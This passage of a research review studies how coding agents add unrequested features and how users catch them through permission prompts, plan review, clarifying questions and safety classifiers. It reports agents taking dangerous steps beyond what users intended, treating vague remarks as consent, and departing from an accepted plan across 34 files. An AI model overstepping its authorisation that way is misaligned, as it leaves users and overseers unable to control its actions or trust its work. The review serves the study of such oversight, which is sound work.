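The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For 75% against 50%, each group needs about 55 people, or 165 across all three. For 60% against 50%, each group needs about 385. A difference that small is a serious possibility, given how far corrections for publication bias reduce the average effect of nudges. In *First Come First Served*, reviewers found the second defect in 52% of cases when it came first and 43% when it came last, but groups of about 50 are far too small to confirm a nine-point gap.

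Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people needed but increases the total number of tasks, because someone who keeps one addition will tend to keep the next. With m tasks per person and a correlation r between one person's results, the required number of results is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. If everyone does four tasks and r is 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 105 results from 27 people instead of 55 results from 55 people.

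Repeated tasks can also make people more watchful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, but it would be safer to ask about additions only after the last task.

### Deciding what counts as requested

The researchers in this experiment choose the addition themselves, so they can pick one that nearly everyone would call unrequested. To apply the results to real sessions, someone has to decide whether each thing the agent added was requested. Kumar and colleagues counted only code changes that followed a prompt asking for none. That rule is easy to apply but misses extras that arrive with requested code.

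A more complete method would adapt the comparison by Kasibatla and colleagues. Two raters first describe the program's behaviour in small statements, such as "the export covers only the chosen dates" or "a failed export runs again". For each one, they ask whether the user requested it, whether the request needed it to work, and whether the task forced a choice that the user had left open. If the answer to all three is no, the behaviour is an unrequested addition. Listing behaviours instead of lines of code also reveals omissions. One participant in their study wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the program lacked a check and let those users open the PDF of any paper.

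As with merged code, the raters should work separately and without knowing what users kept. Their raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose they agree on 85 of 100 behaviours and each labels 80 of them as requested. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53
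```

Two of the researchers in *Looks Fine to Me* sorted participants' messages to the agent by purpose. They agreed on 75% of them, with a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. Judging what a request implied is probably harder than sorting messages by purpose.

Even careful raters will disagree about some additions, such as the invented shop reviews or an export button that greys out while the table is empty. If discussion doesn't settle a case, it stays "unclear", and researchers should calculate the retention rate twice, counting the unclear cases first as requested and then as unrequested. For example, if users keep 80 of 100 clearly unrequested additions and all 40 unclear ones, the two rates are 80% and 86%. Asking the user may not reliably settle the question, because by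 then they have seen the feature and may believe they wanted it all along.

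## What review catches, and what makes additions easier to refuse

Users get several chances to refuse what an agent does. The agent may ask before it runs a command, present a plan before it edits anything, and leave a diff to review at the end. The most detailed figures on how people use these chances come from permission prompts, which concern actions such as running a script or deleting a folder, not features the user didn't ask for.

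### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

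Users could approve 97% of commands and still be checking each one, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless. If only 3% should be refused, a perfectly attentive user would approve the other 97%. To measure attention, someone has to plant a command that users should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a practice environment and knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, judged the same commands. The published counts imply these outcomes:

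| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. But testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so part of the drop may come from these testers making up more of the group after 50 prompts.

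Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default on several subscription plans, which it did a week later. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and developers protecting a live database may well check commands more carefully. Even so, the testers approved about six in seven commands that were meant to look dangerous.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

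### Reviewing code and approving actions

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review the actions they approve as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

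Many developers watch for excess. In the same survey, 51% said they step in when an agent changes more than they requested. When a pull request contains a lot of AI-written code, 57% pay more attention to whether the changes are unnecessarily large or complex. But they can only step in when they notice the excess, and 55% find large or multi-file changes difficult to review. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is direct but self-reported evidence that people keep code to avoid the effort of rewriting it, though the question covered all of an agent's code, not just unrequested additions.

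### Why users refuse plans more often

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of permission requests. This may be because people exercise more judgement when deciding what to build. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before any work is done, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work in progress with a command the user may not understand.

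The gap may have other causes. One is that people choose when to ask for a plan. In interviews for *Waypoint*, a study of plan review, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) found that developers often send small changes straight to the agent and save planning for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. These tasks give them more to disagree with. Developers may also reject a plan to ask for a better version.

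The two percentages also count different things. A task might have one plan but dozens of permission prompts. If a user had an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt, the chance of refusing at least one in a session with n prompts would be

```
1 − 0.97ⁿ
```

With 16 prompts, this is 39%, the same as the rejection rate for plans, so users may say no about as often per task in both cases.

Rejection rates for plans also vary between tools. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. Plan review can become routine too. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said they had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

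A fairer comparison would show "install a CSV library" to half of the users as a line in a plan and to the other half as a permission prompt, at the same point in the same task. If more people refused it in the plan, the form of the question would matter as well as its content.

### What a safety classifier lets through

Auto mode may catch dangerous commands better than people do, but it doesn't check most of the additions in the CSV example. The date filter, the retry logic and the renamed helper are all edits to files inside the project. Anthropic explains that auto mode allows these edits without consulting the classifier because users can review them through version control. This is sensible for safety, but the person reading the diff still has to work out whether anyone wanted the filter.

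Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Kumar and colleagues observed that agents often treat such questions as permission to edit. However, the classifier does not check edits that stay inside the project.

The classifier misses some overreach even among the actions it checks. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had taken a dangerous step beyond what the user intended, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. "Clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

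Auto mode may also leave people with more code to review. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't, though they may have been more productive anyway. If auto mode did cause the increase and a team's total review time stayed the same, each pull request would get a fifth less review time.

### Stating the scope

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what to leave alone. Zhu and colleagues found that a request to preserve existing code removed about a third of the excess in the repairs they tested. With a general instruction, the user also doesn't have to predict a specific addition, such as a date filter, in order to forbid it.

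Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt* is a ready-made version. It says that a bug fix doesn't need the surrounding code cleaned up, that a simple feature doesn't need extra configurability, and that input checks belong only where data enters the program from users or outside services. For the CSV button, this clearly rules out the renamed helper and probably the date filter. The retry logic is less clear, because the prompt rules out error handling only for situations that can't happen, and a server can fail to answer.

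Users may struggle to write good rules of their own. It's hard to write a rule for an action you haven't thought of, and a broad rule leaves the agent to interpret it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. But when asked to approve each action, participants still approved most of the overreaching ones.

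### Approving a plan first

A plan lets the user strike out the date filter while it is still one sentence and not yet code. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for VS Code, to make plans easier to review. Its plans list what is out of scope, separate assumptions from facts the agent has checked, and flag decisions that depart from the request. The user can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or edit the text, and the agent then revises the plan.

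Sixteen participants each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help:

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Participants' requests, questions and other comments | 54 | 83 |
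| Of these, corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Participants' assessable requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Participants were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they did no better on a quiz about the codebase and the plan. All 32 implementations passed the tests for the requested behaviour, and so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tests therefore can't show whether the extra ten minutes were worthwhile.

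The study also didn't count how many surplus features participants removed. Some participants added features of their own, such as a display of how many days remain before a deleted bookmark is permanently erased. Because participants chose them deliberately, these features no longer count as unrequested additions. But a hurried user might approve a plan without reading the line that contains the agent's date filter. The filter would also become part of the agreed task, and a later reviewer who compares the code with the plan would find nothing wrong.

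The agent may also depart from the plan. One participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, and the accepted plan called for a shared module instead. The agent wrote the module, used it in one place, and edited the others individually across 34 files.

Some additions may never appear in the plan. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents work out before coding with a checklist of what they should have worked out. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% about how to make the change, and 41.6% about constraints and testing. A plan that names the export file but says little about the method may not mention the retries.

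### Listing additions separately

A user who wants the button but not the retry logic can decide more easily if the two arrive as separate changes. The agent could deliver the plain export first, then list everything else it has written or would suggest, each with its own Undo button. A kept diff would then be easier to interpret, because the additions would no longer be bundled with the requested code. Nobody appears to have tested this for unrequested additions, though Waypoint's users gave its highlighted decisions a median rating of "very useful".

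Such a list needs a rule for items the user ignores. In Waypoint, an assumption or decision counts as accepted unless the user rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because they feared that requiring confirmation would lead to more routine clicking. A list of additions could instead use different defaults for different items, leaving the date filter out unless the user picks it and keeping the quotation marks unless the user objects.

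Refusing an item shouldn't create work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people marked fewer figures as wrong if they had to supply a replacement for each one. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to install one CSV library may try another, even though the user wanted no new library.

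The main weakness of asking the agent to list its additions is that it has to recognise them. If it treats retries as part of any proper export, it won't list them. A second model could compare the diff with the original request, but it may have learned the same habits.

### Asking before choosing

An agent can also ask before it adds or chooses something, so the user makes an active choice instead of accepting a default. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous. Among those who step in when an agent changes too much, 59% wanted it to check in before departing from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

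Knowing when to ask is difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request, compares how they behave, and asks about the differences. It finds ambiguities but asks many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* filters the questions. With four different models and a limit of five questions per task, it did best of the methods compared on a score that combines how many necessary questions a method asks and how few unnecessary ones.

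Looking for disagreement between programs can miss unrequested additions. If half of the programs write dates as 2026-12-05 and half as 05/12/2026, the difference can prompt a question. But if every program includes three retries, they all behave the same way and no question arises. This method is therefore least likely to reveal the additions and default choices that a model makes most consistently.

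Questions also use up attention. A rough rule is that an agent should ask when

```
chance of a wrong guess × cost of correcting it > cost of the question
```

Suppose a question takes 15 seconds to answer. If the agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong file name and changing it takes a minute, guessing wastes six seconds on average, so the agent should guess. If there is a 30% chance that the user doesn't want a paid service and replacing it takes two hours, guessing wastes 36 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. This comparison assumes that people answer carefully, but each additional question is probably more of a burden than the last. Wu and colleagues found that developers who were more burdened by approval requests and other interruptions were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, though the survey can't establish which causes which.

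### Recording decisions

Aporia, the question-asking tool by Kasibatla and colleagues, also keeps a lasting record of the programmer's decisions. After the programmer types a goal, the questions appear five at a time, each with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and another agent writes tests for each one. The programmer can add decisions the questions didn't cover before telling the agent to build the feature.

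Participants described their programs more accurately with Aporia than with Claude Code. They also made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to the agent's questions, with no measurable increase in mental workload. Nine of the 14 said the questions raised points they hadn't considered. Participants valued the Decision Bank, rated 4.4 out of 5, more than the tests, rated 3.3. Eleven said they didn't always engage with tests, whichever tool had written them.

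Participants didn't always think carefully about the questions. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another said they would normally have refused a limit on reviewers but accepted it because the code already had one. Some found questions irrelevant, too obvious or too detailed, and three had trouble changing direction once they had started. Several would use the approach for critical or unclear tasks but prefer an ordinary agent for small edits.

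It is also unclear whether a tool like Aporia leads to fewer additions. A question such as "should users be able to filter by date?" may suggest a feature that the person answering would never have requested. If people tend to answer yes, the program could end up with more features than it would have had without the tool. People would at least have had a chance to refuse each feature, which is an improvement if the aim is to let them choose deliberately, but not if the aim is less code.

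A record could help most long after the review, when a colleague finds the retry logic and wonders why it is there. Learning from the record that a developer asked for it after a failed export would be a reason to keep it, while learning that the agent chose it would make it easier to remove. However, Aporia covers only behaviour that a test can check, so the renamed helper would not fit naturally into it. Someone would also have to update the record as the program changes.

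### When the smaller change is wrong

All these remedies could make agents too cautious. Suppose a user asks for the exported dates to show the day before the month. The application has one date function, which the export shares with the web page and the invoices. Writing a separate function for the export changes the least behaviour, but then the file and the page show dates in different formats. Changing the shared function keeps them consistent but also alters the invoices, which nobody mentioned. The right choice depends on what the business wants, and a test suite can pass either way.

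A rule that rewards small changes would favour the separate date function even when the company wants one format everywhere. Over years, such changes could leave a program with five date functions that give different results. Reading the request strictly could also discourage an agent from adding useful protections. None of the login systems that Ong and Vikati tested limited password guesses, and an agent told to add nothing would have another reason to leave that limit out. This is why "clearly necessary" matters in Anthropic's wording, although the agent still has to judge what is necessary.

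Mentioning a problem without fixing it is often a good compromise. The agent can write the separate function and say in one sentence that the page still uses the old format. That sentence takes the user a few seconds to read and leaves the wider change to them, provided they don't miss it in a long summary.

### What developers want to decide themselves

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work. They sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each allowed. In 74%, AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In another 10%, it could proceed unless the developer stepped in, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement.

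The limits developers set on AI depended on the kind of work. For coding, testing and running systems, they typically allowed AI to do the work subject to approval. For design and planning, they typically allowed only suggestions, and the odds of accepting more autonomy were 58% lower than for coding. One developer explained the limit on design by saying that misalignment there "can derail entire projects". Developers also accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with.

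When an agent adds an unrequested feature such as the date filter, it makes a design decision about what the product should do, and many of these developers want to make such decisions themselves. But the filter arrives as code, and they are willing to let AI write code for them to approve. Whether they keep control of the design depends on how well they review that code.

The answers describe preferences, and developers may give agents more freedom in practice. Wu and colleagues asked a different group how much autonomy they currently give their agents. Planning ranked lowest of 11 activities, but 34% still gave agents high autonomy for it. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities. Personal habit may therefore matter more than the task, so a single setting for how often an agent asks is unlikely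 to suit everyone.

### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in the details of an underspecified request themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

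Under this guidance, an agent should pick a CSV library without asking but take great care before deleting a file. The guidance is less clear about a harmless date filter, which a model could treat either as a detail it is supposed to fill in or as overstepping.

Anthropic's sample prompt is more specific about extras, but developers have to choose to add it to their own instructions. The people most likely to add it have already noticed that the model does too much, while users who overlook the additions have no reason to look for a fix.
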